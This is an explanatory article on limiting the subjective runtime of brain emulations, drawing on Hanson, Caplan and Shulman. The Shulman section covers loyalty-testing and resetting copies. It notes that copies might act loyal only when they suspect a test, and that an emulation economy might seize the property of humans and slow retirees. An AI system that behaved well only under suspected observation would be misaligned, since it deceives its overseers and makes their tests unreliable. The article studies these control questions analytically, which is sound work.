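# Limiting the subjective lifetime of emulated minds and retiring them to slow speeds

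## What a limit on subjective years would limit

A runtime cap is a proposed limit on how much experience an emulated mind may live through before its operator ends it, returns it to an earlier condition or slows it down. An emulated mind, or brain emulation, is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. Writers who expect emulations to arrive often expect them to run far faster than biological brains, so that a single copy could live through centuries in a few calendar months. No human mind has ever lasted that long. The cap is meant to address worries that such a mind would stop learning, and that it would stop caring about what it cared about when people decided to trust it.

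### Emulations, copies and saved states

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sharply distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation can match a brain's outputs by any method, while an emulation must do so by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist would either recall the event or find that it had no memory of it.

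With present methods, mapping a brain destroys it. Researchers would first record activity in living brains to learn how neurons respond to their inputs. They would then chemically preserve one person's brain after death, slice it, image the slices and trace every connection to produce a wiring diagram called a connectome. Software would use this diagram to compute, in steps of a fraction of a millisecond, how each neuron responds to the neurons that feed it. A robotic or virtual body would provide sensory input and carry out movements.

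An emulated mind is a very large set of numbers that a computer keeps updating. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, estimates their size at roughly two petabytes, based on 170 trillion synapses (the contacts between neurons) at about 100 bits each. An operator can store the numbers at any moment as a saved state and start new copies from it.

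Suppose an engineer agrees to be scanned at forty. An operator can start one copy or ten thousand from her saved state. These copies form a lineage. They all remember the same forty years but diverge as soon as they start running. The operator can also save one of them after ten years of work and start new copies from that later state, which begin with fifty years of memory. A cap therefore needs a rule for counting years. If the count starts at zero for every new copy, an operator can run a copy to its limit, save it, start another from where it stopped, and repeat this indefinitely. To prevent this, the cap has to count the years along each copy's line of descent, back to an agreed starting state.

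### The arithmetic of subjective time

The speed factor is subjective time divided by calendar time. Turned around:

calendar time = subjective time ÷ speed factor

At a speed factor of 1,000, an emulated mind experiences a century in 36.5 calendar days. A human supervisor who checks in once a week would find the mind about 19 years older each time.

| Speed factor | Calendar time for a subjective century | Subjective time in one calendar week |
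|---|---|---|
| 1/120 | 12,000 years | 1.4 hours |
| 1 | 100 years | 1 week |
| 5 | 20 years | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 36.5 days | about 19 years |

A thousand copies that each run for one year at human speed do the same thousand subjective years of work as one copy that runs for a year at 1,000 times human speed, but none of them ages more than a year. A cap on each emulation's runtime therefore limits how much any one emulation changes from its starting state, but not how much work emulations do in total.

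### What happens when the time is up

Deletion ends the copy, and none of the changes from its run survive. Reset is no gentler for the copy that reached the limit, but it replaces that copy with a fresh one made from an earlier saved state. Colleagues would then meet the same person, with the skills she had at the start of the run and no memory of the years since. Carl Shulman's security proposal, which has trusted copies run briefly from a tested state, relies on reset.

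Slow retirement ends the copy's work but keeps it running at a much lower speed factor. At a factor of 1/1,000, a retired copy would live through 36.5 days in a calendar century. It keeps its memories and whatever character it has acquired. The economist Robin Hanson forecasts this kind of retirement for emulated workers.

A cap can also apply to a whole life or to time in one role. A limit on a whole life would allow each copy, say, fifty subjective years from its starting state, however it spends them. A limit on a role might let a copy guard a data centre for two subjective years and then move to other work at full speed. This protects the post while letting the mind keep changing elsewhere. Deletion and reset can enforce either limit. Strictly speaking, slow retirement fits only the limit on a role, because a retired copy keeps adding subjective years, though very few per calendar year.

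### Rigidity and value drift

Rigidity is the loss of the ability to learn new things or revise old habits and beliefs. Value drift is change over time in what a mind cares about, measured from what it cared about when someone tested or trusted it. Either can occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both are reasons to distrust a very old copy. Rigidity partly counteracts value drift, since a mind that can no longer change its views drifts less.

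An employer would find that a copy whose habits and beliefs have become rigid after 150 subjective years is slow to learn new tools. A security officer might prefer it to a younger colleague, because its values will very probably be the same next year as they were last year. A copy that stays as open as a twenty-year-old would suit the employer but worry the security officer. A copy's values might also drift for a century before it becomes rigid, and the rigidity would then preserve the drifted values.

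The best place for the limit depends on whether one fears rigidity or drift. To prevent rigidity, the limit should fall when learning slows down, but to prevent drift it should fall before values have moved far, which may be early, while the mind is most adaptable. A single number of years will rarely suit both aims. Drift can also be an improvement. A copy may come to care more about strangers than it did on the day of its test, and a reset would undo that change along with the bad ones.

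### Why an emulation might change as it runs

Accumulated experience changes any mind that can learn, and it would change an emulation even if the model were perfect. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, note that a replica of a human brain may behave in unintended ways if it meets different inputs, and they compare identical twins, who can lead very different lives. The inputs of a fast emulation would be peculiar. At a speed factor of 1,000, a one-minute remark by a biological colleague lasts nearly seventeen subjective hours, so almost all of the copy's company would have to be other fast emulations. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as one of the large risks: an uploaded human would be very powerful through fast, self-modified thought and at the same time disconnected from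 humanity. (Self-modification is a poor target for a runtime cap. A copy that can edit itself could alter its values in an afternoon.)

A scan of a seventy-year-old brain would capture the losses that the brain had already suffered. Because software has no tissue to deteriorate, the emulation would go on aging biologically only if the modellers wrote the processes of aging into the model, in which case it would age in subjective time. They might do so deliberately, for fidelity, or without noticing, because they fitted their equations to data from aging tissue. Leaving those processes out could in principle remove whatever rigidity they cause, but not the rigidity that comes from having learned a great deal.

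The least familiar cause is error in the modelled rules for how synapses change, which the 2026 memo emphasizes most. The memo sorts neural processes by timescale. Neurons respond to their inputs within milliseconds, and the equations for these responses are based on decades of experiments. Short-term changes in synaptic strength last from hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. Long-term strengthening and weakening, which underlie learning, take minutes to hours, and the growth and pruning of synapses takes days to weeks. Slower processes involve more molecular machinery and are less well understood, partly because they are hard to measure. To learn the slow rules directly, researchers would have to follow individual synapses in an intact brain for days, but the imaging methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue.

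The memo's author then argues from drugs and genes that small errors here would matter. Common antidepressants alter emotional processing. Benzodiazepines and lack of sleep both impair memory formation. Changing one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. Yet patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that the fast dynamics are robust and the slow rules delicate. An emulation with slightly wrong rules would therefore probably be coherent and recognisable, but with altered learning, emotional regulation and personality, like the original person after chronic exposure to a drug. The author adds that wrong rules might push the model into states that no biological brain can enter.

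This argument rests on an analogy, and no one has tested it on an emulation. The analogy could understate or overstate the risk. A drug acts on a brain whose self-regulating mechanisms are all present and often counteract it, whereas a faulty rule may be part of those mechanisms and act at every update for as long as the copy runs. But a model with sound regulation elsewhere might compensate for a small error indefinitely. The argument does show that a short test offers little protection, because a copy could pass every examination in its first subjective month and still be slowly becoming someone else.

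Better modelling could remove copied aging and faulty rules, so a cap meant to address them would be a stopgap until the modelling improved. No one can remove accumulated experience without also removing the copy's ability to learn, so the lasting case for a cap has to rest on what long experience does to a mind.

### Where the technology stands

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the whole, and that the first release of that map included 104 fully checked cells out of about 16,000. Existing human-scale simulations are feasibility studies that fill in the missing wiring by statistical guesswork. The best known, from Fudan University in China, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on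 some 14,000 graphics processors at between 1/65 and 1/119 of real time. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that it covered about five minutes of biological time. The team extrapolated the wiring from a scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has.

A larger run followed in September 2026, when *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The paper reports how well the program scales across processors, but not its speed relative to real time. The model's synapses never change. It leaves out plasticity, the brain's capacity to alter its own connections, because the biological evidence does not yet support reliable settings for it across a whole brain. One of the program's methods for saving memory depends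 on this omission. Instead of storing synapses, the program regenerates them from a random seed whenever it needs them, which cut memory use to about a fifth in a smaller test. This method would not work for a simulated brain that learned, because the program would have to store what the brain had learned.

That omission is typical. According to the memo, most demonstrations and feasibility estimates hold the synapses frozen, and a frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It could form no new memories. It would be perfectly rigid in the sense used above, and its values could not drift through learning, so a cap would have nothing to prevent. Such a model could still count as a "minimal brain emulation" under the criteria in a web summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, which cover neurons, wiring, cell types and spike timing but not long-term plasticity. Schons,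 a co-author of the report, argues in his own essay that any viable emulation must include plasticity, and that no existing model has all the components he lists.

Forecasts put human emulation decades away. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, places a functional digital twin of the human brain about twenty years away. Schons expects the first human emulation within the next few decades, as does the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. These last two forecasts are hardly independent, because an Allen Institute scientist co-wrote Schons's 2025 report.

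The memo estimates that the emulation would run at about five times human speed at most on current hardware. It assumes a fleet of 20,000 H100-class Nvidia processors, the number needed to hold the synapses in memory. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and all processors must synchronise before the next step begins. To run at N times human speed, the fleet has to finish each step within 100/N microseconds. Each processor handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs roughly 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, it has 20 microseconds per step, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times, it has 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the update. At 1,000 times, it would have 0.1 microseconds, while Feng and colleagues report that a single hop between nodes on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds.

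Cost would also end most runs long before a regulator did. The memo puts the rent for such a fleet at about $40,000 an hour. At five times human speed, a subjective century would take twenty calendar years and cost about $7 billion.

These figures are rough. According to the memo, the ideas are its author's own, but an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed hardware accounting. The figures also assume present-day chips and a biologically detailed model. Purpose-built hardware or a compressed model could be faster. The memo cites an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second might suffice for the brain's cognitive work, hundreds of times less than its own figure for a full emulation. A model that small could run on far fewer processors, which would ease the problem of communication between them. But the memo expresses doubt that compression would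 preserve how a person's thoughts and beliefs develop over months or years. Compression, the most likely way to reach high speeds, is therefore also a likely source of the unfaithful long-term change that a cap is supposed to contain.

A debate that assumes speed factors of a thousand or more is therefore about hardware or models that do not yet exist, and parts of it depend heavily on that assumption. A cap of fifty subjective years would take effect after eighteen days at 1,000 times human speed, and after ten years at five times human speed. Ten years is long enough for people outside to watch a copy change, compare it with its saved state and argue about what to do. But testing the cap would also be slow, because someone would have to run an emulation for ten years to find out what fifty subjective years do to it. Until then, the best evidence about long-lived minds has to come from humans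 and other systems that learn.

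## Retirement at slow speed in Hanson's emulation economy

Economics offers a reason to think that employers would stop using very old emulations even without a rule requiring it, though nobody can yet observe an emulation aging. In *The Age of Em* (revised in 2018), Hanson (2016) considers how competition would affect emulated workers, or "ems", if firms could copy them cheaply. In his scenario, wages fall until they barely cover the rent on a worker's hardware. The economy doubles about once a month, the typical worker runs at 1,000 times human speed, and the whole era lasts a year or two by the calendar. As workers accumulate experience, they become more specialized to one environment and less able to adapt to others. Within a few subjective centuries, they can no longer compete with younger workers and have to retire. They can then slow down instead of ending, because slow minds are cheap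 to run.

Hanson presents the limit as a forecast and does not propose it as a safety measure. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation, in which old workers retire because they earn too little, whether or not their values have changed. He comes closest to criticizing speed when he lists emulations that run too fast among likely market failures.

Competition therefore limits rigidity but not value drift. A copy that has stopped caring about the people it serves, but still does excellent work, would keep its job in Hanson's economy. Competition also requires a competitor, and an emulation that runs a government has no younger rival to undercut it. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be easier to sustain among emulations than among humans, partly because a leader could run faster than everyone else.

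### Peak age and the length of a career

Most workers in this economy are older than typical human office workers. Hanson puts the age of peak productivity at fifty subjective years or more, depending on the job, and expects most emulations to be near that age. He also expects older minds to lie less, commit fewer crimes and prefer peace to excitement, as older humans tend to. This value drift would be welcome, but he is extrapolating from human lifetimes to much longer ones.

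An employer who has trained one copy to its peak can save it there and start new copies from that state for as long as the job stays the same. Most copies in Hanson's scenario are started this way and end or retire after a few hours' work. Using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the employer loses whatever they would have learned from the task. Some copies must therefore run for years to keep up with new tools and customers, and these grow old. In a question-and-answer piece for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson gives them a useful career of perhaps one subjective century, somewhat less than the few centuries in his book, though neither figure is based on measurement.

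A small loss of flexibility could end such a career. A human firm often keeps a slightly outdated employee because training a replacement takes years, but an emulation's employer can train one replacement and spread the cost over a million copies. Retirement in this economy would therefore be weak evidence of serious rigidity, though it would produce good data on when decline sets in. Hanson points out that workers could see their own futures by watching older copies in the same jobs. At a speed factor of 1,000, the oldest copies would reach their second century within about ten weeks. Anyone who wanted to set a cap could use the same record.

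### Do minds rot as software does?

Hanson bases his expectation of decline on a very general hypothesis, which he states in his Overcoming Bias post *Why Does Software Rot?*, that systems which adapt to a context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. He sees this pattern in human and animal brains, software, product design, species and individual cells. In a later post he adds firms, empires and legal systems, and says he knows of no data on whether cities, languages or professions age. He contrasts these systems with simple objects such as a chair, which decays because its materials do, and a carpenter can replace those. A complex adaptive system has many interrelated parts that keep changing to suit conditions, and they rarely stay separate enough for anyone to replace the bad ones.

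Hanson knows the software case first-hand from nine years as a research programmer. Each new feature creates dependencies among the parts of a program, so each later change takes more work, until rewriting the program takes less work than patching it again. He still held this view in 2025, in the interview behind Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*. He distinguished rot from technical debt, which programmers create by cutting corners and can fix later, and argued that very few systems survive forty or fifty years without a complete restart.

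The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disputes this in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015), offering the Linux kernel as a counterexample. It began as one programmer's tool for a single type of personal computer. By 2015, more than 14,000 people had contributed over 20 million lines of code, and it ran much of the internet and formed the basis of Android's kernel. Lemire credits its modularity. When a phone makes no sound, the fault probably lies in a sound driver of a few thousand lines, and an engineer can ignore the rest. He argues that brains have a similar structure, since a stroke may take away someone's sight but not their ability to walk. He also does not accept that accumulating memories must slow a mind down. He learned the flute nearly forty years earlier and doubts that the remaining memories slow him at anything else.

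Lemire also proposes a test. If updates damage a system, software that programmers change often should age faster than software they seldom touch, and he believes the opposite is true.

Hanson's reply in Overcoming Bias depends on a distinction between content and architecture. Content is whatever one can add or change without disturbing the rest of the system, and architecture is everything else. The more content people have fitted to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. Linux could grow so large because its core design suited a stable problem. When a problem needs a different core design, programmers mostly have to start again.

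This reply saves the hypothesis but weakens its application to emulations. If a system with a suitable architecture can accumulate content for decades, then experience alone does not make it rigid. Problems arise only when new conditions require a different architecture. People have used the same basic brain plan for foraging, law and computer programming, which suggests that it is fairly general. But habits learned early may serve as architecture for everything learned later. Programmers' main remedy, redesigning the architecture, would be unavailable for these habits, because Hanson expects brains to remain so poorly understood that emulations allow only a limited set of tweaks.

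The evidence from software cannot settle this. Linux and Apache survived, but Lemire's list leaves out the programs that people abandoned because nobody could change them any more. Linux dates from 1991 and has not yet reached the age at which Hanson expects a restart. But Hanson can explain any long-lived program by saying that its architecture happened to suit its problem, which makes his hypothesis hard to refute. Lemire asks for a way to measure the age of software, and without one he and Hanson are arguing from individual examples. The human evidence is also confounded, because brain tissue deteriorates while people gain experience. Commenters in an Overcoming Bias thread make this point, noting that liver and muscle cells decline too and that nobody attributes their decline to learning.

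A different comment in the Overcoming Bias thread is more useful for thinking about caps. A system may lose flexibility because people have adapted its architecture to particular content, or it may stay just as flexible as before but fail because the world has changed beyond what it can handle. In both cases, an employer would see an old worker who cannot do the new job.

Comparing emulated workers run at different speeds would show whether old workers fail because the world changes or because experience makes their minds less flexible. Three subjective centuries at a speed factor of 1,000 take about 110 calendar days, during which Hanson's economy doubles between three and four times. At a factor of 10,000 they take eleven days, and the economy grows by less than a third. The faster worker should therefore stay competitive for many more subjective years if the changing world is the cause,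 but both should fail at about the same subjective age if the cause is lost flexibility. Only the second result would support a cap counted in subjective years, while the first would favour retraining or replacing workers on a calendar schedule. Hanson's model includes some of both causes. He notes that workers slower than a factor of 1,000 would see their jobs change before their careers ended.

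Hanson also recognises an exception to rot. Species that live in many environments seem to have stayed adaptable over vast stretches of time, even though every organism in them ages. In Overcoming Bias, he suggests that keeping these species adaptable has continually taken a lot of resources, and that individuals evolved to decay because this took fewer resources than preserving them. His emulation economy has a similar arrangement. Copies of fresh scans of young humans eventually replace worn-out workers, so the supply of new minds stays flexible. He adds that the era might end if engineers learned to redesign brains substantially.

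### Paying for a slow retirement

Deleting an old worker would cost an employer almost nothing, so retirement has to be very cheap if it is to compete. Hanson's argument that it would be starts from the price of speed. A brain does its work through billions of cells operating in parallel, and their signals change far more slowly than those in electronic circuits. Hanson therefore argues in a post on Overcoming Bias that running a mind twice as fast should take about twice the hardware, up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that range each further gain in speed costs disproportionately more. (On present hardware, by the 2026 memo's estimate, the range would end at about five times human speed.)

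If cost is proportional to speed, a subjective year costs the same at any speed. A worker at 1,000 pays a thousand times as much per calendar year as a retiree at human speed, and gets a thousand times as much life for it. Slowing down reduces only the bill per calendar year. Investments, however, also pay by the calendar year. Once a retiree's investment returns cover the hardware bill, the retiree can run indefinitely without working. The sum required is

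endowment = speed factor × yearly rent at human speed ÷ yearly rate of return

Suppose that hardware rent, including energy and cooling, stays constant, and that investments double every month along with the economy. The continuously compounded return is then about 8.3 times the principal per year, so perpetual retirement at human speed costs 1/8.3 of a year's rent at that speed, or about 44 days' rent. Since a subjective day costs the same at any speed, a worker running at 1,000 times human speed spends that much on rent in 63 calendar minutes. Someone with a career of a subjective century would have to set aside little more than a thousandth of the career's total rent.

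The catch is how long the era lasts. The table assumes that it ends two calendar years after the worker retires.

| Retiree's speed factor | Endowment, as subjective time of a worker's hardware rent | Subjective life in two calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 years | 2,000 years |
| 50 | 6 years | 100 years |
| 1 | 44 days | 2 years |
| 1/1,000 | 63 minutes | 17.5 hours |

After a century of work, an emulation that retires to human speed has two years of leisure, while one that retires to a thousandth of human speed experiences less than a day. Hanson acknowledges this problem, writing that the instability of the emulations' civilisation would limit how long slow retirees could expect to live.

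The price per subjective year is the same in every row, about 6 percent of the hardware cost. Compound returns produce the whole discount, and running slower only makes the purchase smaller. Under these assumptions, a retiree could buy another subjective century for six subjective years' rent by running at 50 times human speed. Very slow retirement makes sense for someone who has almost no savings or is betting on the future. A retiree who pauses for a month and leaves the money invested can afford twice as much life afterwards. The delay increases expected subjective years as long as the chance of losing everything that month is below one half.

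All this depends on extraordinary growth, which the economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, does not expect. On Econlib he calls monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim", because zoning, regulation and scarce resources would prevent it, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. In an exchange Caplan reproduces there, Hanson answers that the same objection would have ruled out the jumps in growth from farming and industry. Caplan replies that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles.

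Slow retirement would still be affordable if Caplan were right, though it would cost more. If investments doubled in value every ten years, perpetual retirement at human speed would cost over fourteen subjective years of a worker's rent, a lot for someone earning near-subsistence wages. At a thousandth of human speed, it would cost about five days' rent. A slower economy might also take much longer to give way to whatever follows it, which would give retirees more time to enjoy.

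### The slowest speed worth paying for

Slowing down lowers a retiree's costs only up to a point, because a mind needs storage even when it is barely running. Halving the speed halves the cost of computing but leaves the cost of memory unchanged. Once the two costs are equal, halving the speed saves a quarter of the total, the next halving saves a sixth of what remains, and the savings soon become trivial. The slowest emulations should therefore run at roughly the speed where computing and memory cost the same.

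To estimate that speed, Hanson asked the research group AI Impacts how much the brain stores and computes. In *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Grace (2015) reports that the slowest speed worth paying for is between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth, assuming that the prices of computing and memory keep falling at similar rates. At the middle estimate, a retired emulation would experience six thousandths of a second in a two-year era, or three seconds if the era lasted a thousand years. At the fastest speed in the range, it would experience about a minute in two years. Grace remarks that immortality at such speeds looks much like dying.

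The range covers a factor of a hundred million, and commenters on Overcoming Bias doubted that so loose an estimate was useful. They also disagreed with Hanson about whether the relative prices of memory and processing have been steady. If the price of processing fell faster than the price of memory, the slowest worthwhile speed would rise. The uncertainty hardly matters for a retiree in a short era, since every speed in the range is too slow for a conversation.

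Storage can be expensive, which matters more. The fleet in the 2026 memo has to be large enough to hold one brain's synapses in fast memory, however slowly the mind runs. Below about five times human speed, the retiree would be paying for processors that mostly sat idle. A thousand retirees could instead take turns on one fleet, each running for about a subjective week while the others' saved states stayed on cheap disks. Each would average 1/200 of human speed. Life would seem to the retiree to run at a normal pace, but the calendar would jump more than three years between one week and the next. Copying two petabytes in and out takes time, which favours long turns.

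### Slower drift, and a faster world

A retiree running at a thousandth of human speed changes a thousand times more slowly by the calendar than a human. If someone's values typically shift noticeably over ten subjective years, this retiree's values would take ten thousand calendar years to shift as much. Slowing down doesn't reduce the change per subjective year, because the retiree still learns, forgets and broods at the usual subjective rate. Any fault in the modelled synapse rules would also do the same damage per subjective year.

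Slow retirement offers practical protection because the retiree takes so long to act. A plot that took a subjective week to arrange would take nineteen calendar years, giving human supervisors plenty of time to follow it. But whoever controls the hardware can speed the retiree up again, and any drift in its values would remain. A reset would have removed that drift, provided that nobody kept a copy of the later state.

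On each calendar day, a working population running at 1,000 times human speed lives through 2.7 years, while the slow retiree lives through 86 seconds. The retiree would see the economy double every 44 subjective minutes. Its values stay about as close to what they were on the day of the test as a thinking mind's can, but they fall out of step with those of the people around it faster than any human's ever have. Hanson compares retirees to ghosts. In his virtual cities, the default view of a space leaves them out, although anyone may ask to see them.

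Ghosts would matter to society if they owned a large share of its wealth. Hanson expects wages to be more equal than ours but speeds and lifespans to be much less equal, and he notes that indefinite lifespans could increase wealth inequality. If investments and the economy both double every month, a retiree who reinvests everything keeps a constant share of the economy, even though their money grows almost seventeen-million-fold in two years. The share shrinks if they spend the returns. Retirees as a group would have to save more than workers do to become dominant, which is possible because their living costs are so low.

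Slow retirees would have little voting power if votes were weighted by speed, which Hanson considers because one vote per emulation works badly where anyone can make copies. A retiree at a thousandth of human speed would have a millionth of the vote of a worker at 1,000 times human speed, and less than a minute and a half of thinking time per calendar day to decide how to use it. Property would not be weighted by speed, so a slow retiree could hire fast agents to manage an estate and press its interests. Values from an earlier period could then keep some influence, even if the retiree noticed little of what the agents did.

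A reader asked on Overcoming Bias whether any mechanism could reliably protect a slowed emulation's investments. Hanson's book, in a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, addresses a similar question about biological humans, whom he expects to live off investments much as retirees do. Societies today do not kill their retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten legal and financial systems on which everyone relies, and partly because of personal ties. Emulations might spare humans for the same reasons, and retired emulations are vulnerable in similar ways.

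Caplan responds that emulations live through millennia in a calendar year, so even if each generation has only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance per calendar year is about 40 percent. His figures imply roughly a hundred generations a year, and over a two-year era the risk would reach 64 percent. Hanson says in the exchange on Econlib that he offered only "a reasonable hope" and can say little about what follows the era.

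The calculation treats each generation as an independent danger. This may overstate the risk, since an arrangement that has lasted fifty generations has probably shown some strength. But slowness does expose a retiree to many decisions by other people for each year the retiree experiences. At a thousandth of human speed, a retiree would face that 64 percent risk in less than a day of subjective time.

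### Would anyone bother to retire them?

Caplan's more basic objection is that the workers would have no say. Firms would choose whom to copy, and he asks on Econlib why they would not choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He also asks why their creators would promise a comfortable indefinite retirement when they could threaten hunger, pain or sudden death. He later went further, and Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* quotes him as holding that emulations would own nothing. A worker who owns nothing cannot save even 44 days' rent, so retirement would depend entirely on an owner's generosity. Caplan does not think robots can be conscious, which would leave an owner little reason to be generous.

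Hanson replies that the most productive people alive are the best guide to productive emulations, and that those he knows are nothing like robots. He says that none of the dozens of articles he used on worker productivity recommended robot-like workers or torture. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* he adds that slavery has been rare in history. The book gives another reason to doubt that slavery would spread, which is that slave owners gain little when wages are close to the cost of hardware.

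Caplan's best answer, on Econlib, is that research on motivation studies people who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they worked quickly and well on a very complex task under the threat of death. He argues that threats failed in other slave economies because masters could not tell how much a worker was capable of, whereas an owner of many near-identical copies would know. Hanson's evidence does leave out workers who cannot quit, but a single weapons programme is weak evidence of how such workers perform in general.

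Hanson and Caplan disagree less about docility than they seem to. Hanson expects the surviving workers to be agreeable, conscientious, seldom anxious and willing to work twelve hours per subjective day. Such people might well accept retirement, or deletion, without a fight. But he still expects them to have human personalities, disagree with one another and form their own attachments, and much of the dispute is about this point. When Caplan checked claims from five random pages of the book, he judged 80 percent of them wrong. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson tallied the same verdicts and got 63 percent, or 31 percent without the objections that assume robot-like workers.

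Hanson's strongest reply on retirement rests on how the technology would begin. The first scans would destroy the brain, so he argues in Overcoming Bias that the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment for their copies or die against their will. A volunteer could insist on a retirement clause before the scan. The copy would have to rely on others to honour it several subjective centuries later, but at a speed factor of 1,000 only months would have passed on the calendar, so the lawyers who drafted the clause would probably still be practising.

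## The security argument for short runs from a tested copy

Employers in Hanson's scenario stop using a worker after a century or more, when its skills are no longer in demand. Someone worried about value drift would want to stop using the worker much earlier. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how an operator could do this by keeping runs far shorter than a human career. Its superorganisms are groups of related emulations, each willing to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims, and short runs keep those aims the same in every member.

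### Test, run briefly, replace

Every copy made from the same saved state starts with the same motives, loyalties and dispositions, so what testers learn from some copies applies to the rest. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. If the copies prove loyal, the operator starts as many more as the work requires, runs each one briefly, then replaces it with a fresh copy of the same state, "preventing ideological drift".

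Testers could offer 3,000 different bribes to 3,000 copies of an emulation, none of which had seen a staged bribe before. A human security service can't do this, because an officer who has turned down one staged bribe will be suspicious of the next. If every copy refused, the testers could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one copy in a thousand would accept a bribe of that kind. That would be an excellent record for a human guard, but it would still allow up to a million failures among a billion copies. The test also would not cover temptations that nobody thought to stage.

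Copies may also guess that they are being tested. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations they cannot tell from reality. He also expects them to suspect a simulation whenever their situation is unusual, which would make them especially loyal at such moments. This weakens the tests, since a copy may refuse a bribe only because it thinks the offer is staged. But the same suspicion discourages disloyalty in a real post for as long as the copy cannot rule out a simulation, and a copy that runs for a day has little time to do that.

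Test results go out of date as a copy runs. Shulman writes only of a "limited time" before deletion, but a sensible rule would be to run copies no longer than testers have watched other copies run. Testers would have plenty of time for this, since at a speed factor of 1,000 they could watch a subjective month in 44 minutes. (At five times human speed, a subjective year would take 73 days.) Covering the variety of experiences a copy might have is harder. Testers can cover most of what might happen in a short run, because two copies that have each lived an hour since the save have had similar experiences. After ten years the copies have had different colleagues, losses and ideas, and testers would need to stage decades of convincing history to sample even a few of the possibilities.

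### Why short runs would also pay

Shulman expects the same methods to be profitable. Fatigue, distraction and boredom lower people's output, and sleep stops it. An operator could save a worker's state regularly and find the point at which it was most productive. For each short task, the operator would start a copy from that point, have it do the task and then delete it. For a longer job, one copy would first learn what the job required. The operator would then save that copy's state and start further copies from it to do the separate parts. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold for tasks that take under an hour.

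Hanson calls such brief copies "spurs", and many of their tasks take a subjective hour. In his scenario, they cut costs by a factor of two or three, and much of that saving would come from avoiding rest. Someone who works twelve hours per subjective day needs hardware for all twenty-four, while a spur that ends after twelve hours of work needs it for only twelve.

Spurs can also keep secrets. A police spur could search private files, report only the crimes it found and then end without revealing anything else it saw. Hanson expects similar uses in counselling and auditing. He also describes a "safe", where spurs of two emulations confer and only a single bit comes out. One emulation can use it to show another that they would agree if they could share what they know. These uses would call for short runs even if values never drifted, because the operator wants what the copy learned to be erased.

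Shulman sees larger gains in training. An operator could put thousands or millions of copies through different courses, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the others. The operator could also alter the software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would impair the copies or make them mentally ill, but a few might help. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the rest, so Shulman expects superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market.

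This training undermines the security argument because each improved template is a changed mind, which the loyalty tests on the old template no longer cover. Shulman warns that intense competition could force the spread of alterations that raise productivity but also the risk of insanity or changed values. A lineage that froze its template to preserve its values would fall behind one that kept improving its template.

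### Hanson's reply

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that a lineage of brief copies of one central mind could innovate much less. Copies that stay in different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge their adaptations into a single mind. The copy that does best on average may be much worse at each job than that job's best specialist.

If one copy of an emulated mind learns accounting while another learns to negotiate, nobody knows how to combine the changes so that one mind has both skills. Programmers can often merge two people's work on a program because the changes affect different lines, but the two copies have probably altered overlapping sets of synapses.

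Shulman's procedure allows for specialists, since an operator can save a new state after each piece of training. A lineage could keep a thousand templates, one for each trade. That would deal with Hanson's point about averages, but each template would need its own loyalty tests, and the negotiator would still not learn what the accountant had learned.

Hanson also doubts that anyone can keep a mind's values fixed while the rest of it adapts. He thinks Shulman pictures values as a small static file that takes almost no resources to store in every part of a large system. Hanson thinks values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, and that finding and removing differences might take a lot of resources. Resetting avoids this problem because it restores the whole mind without anyone having to locate its values, but it also erases the skills learned during the run.

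Hanson also questions how much shared values would help. He notes that teams and firms share values more closely than nations do, and that even people with identical values may coordinate badly. He argues that property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the gains Shulman describes, since copies can agree to the terms of their lives before they are created. He accepts that workers copied from one intensely trained emulation would coordinate a bit better, but sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

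Contracts need someone to enforce them, however, and Shulman's and Hanson's views on enforcement are closer than they appear. Shulman suggests that regulators might need emulated police with stable values, and the rulers in Hanson's book put spurs in high-trust roles. They disagree over whether short runs from a common template would spread from these roles to most of the economy.

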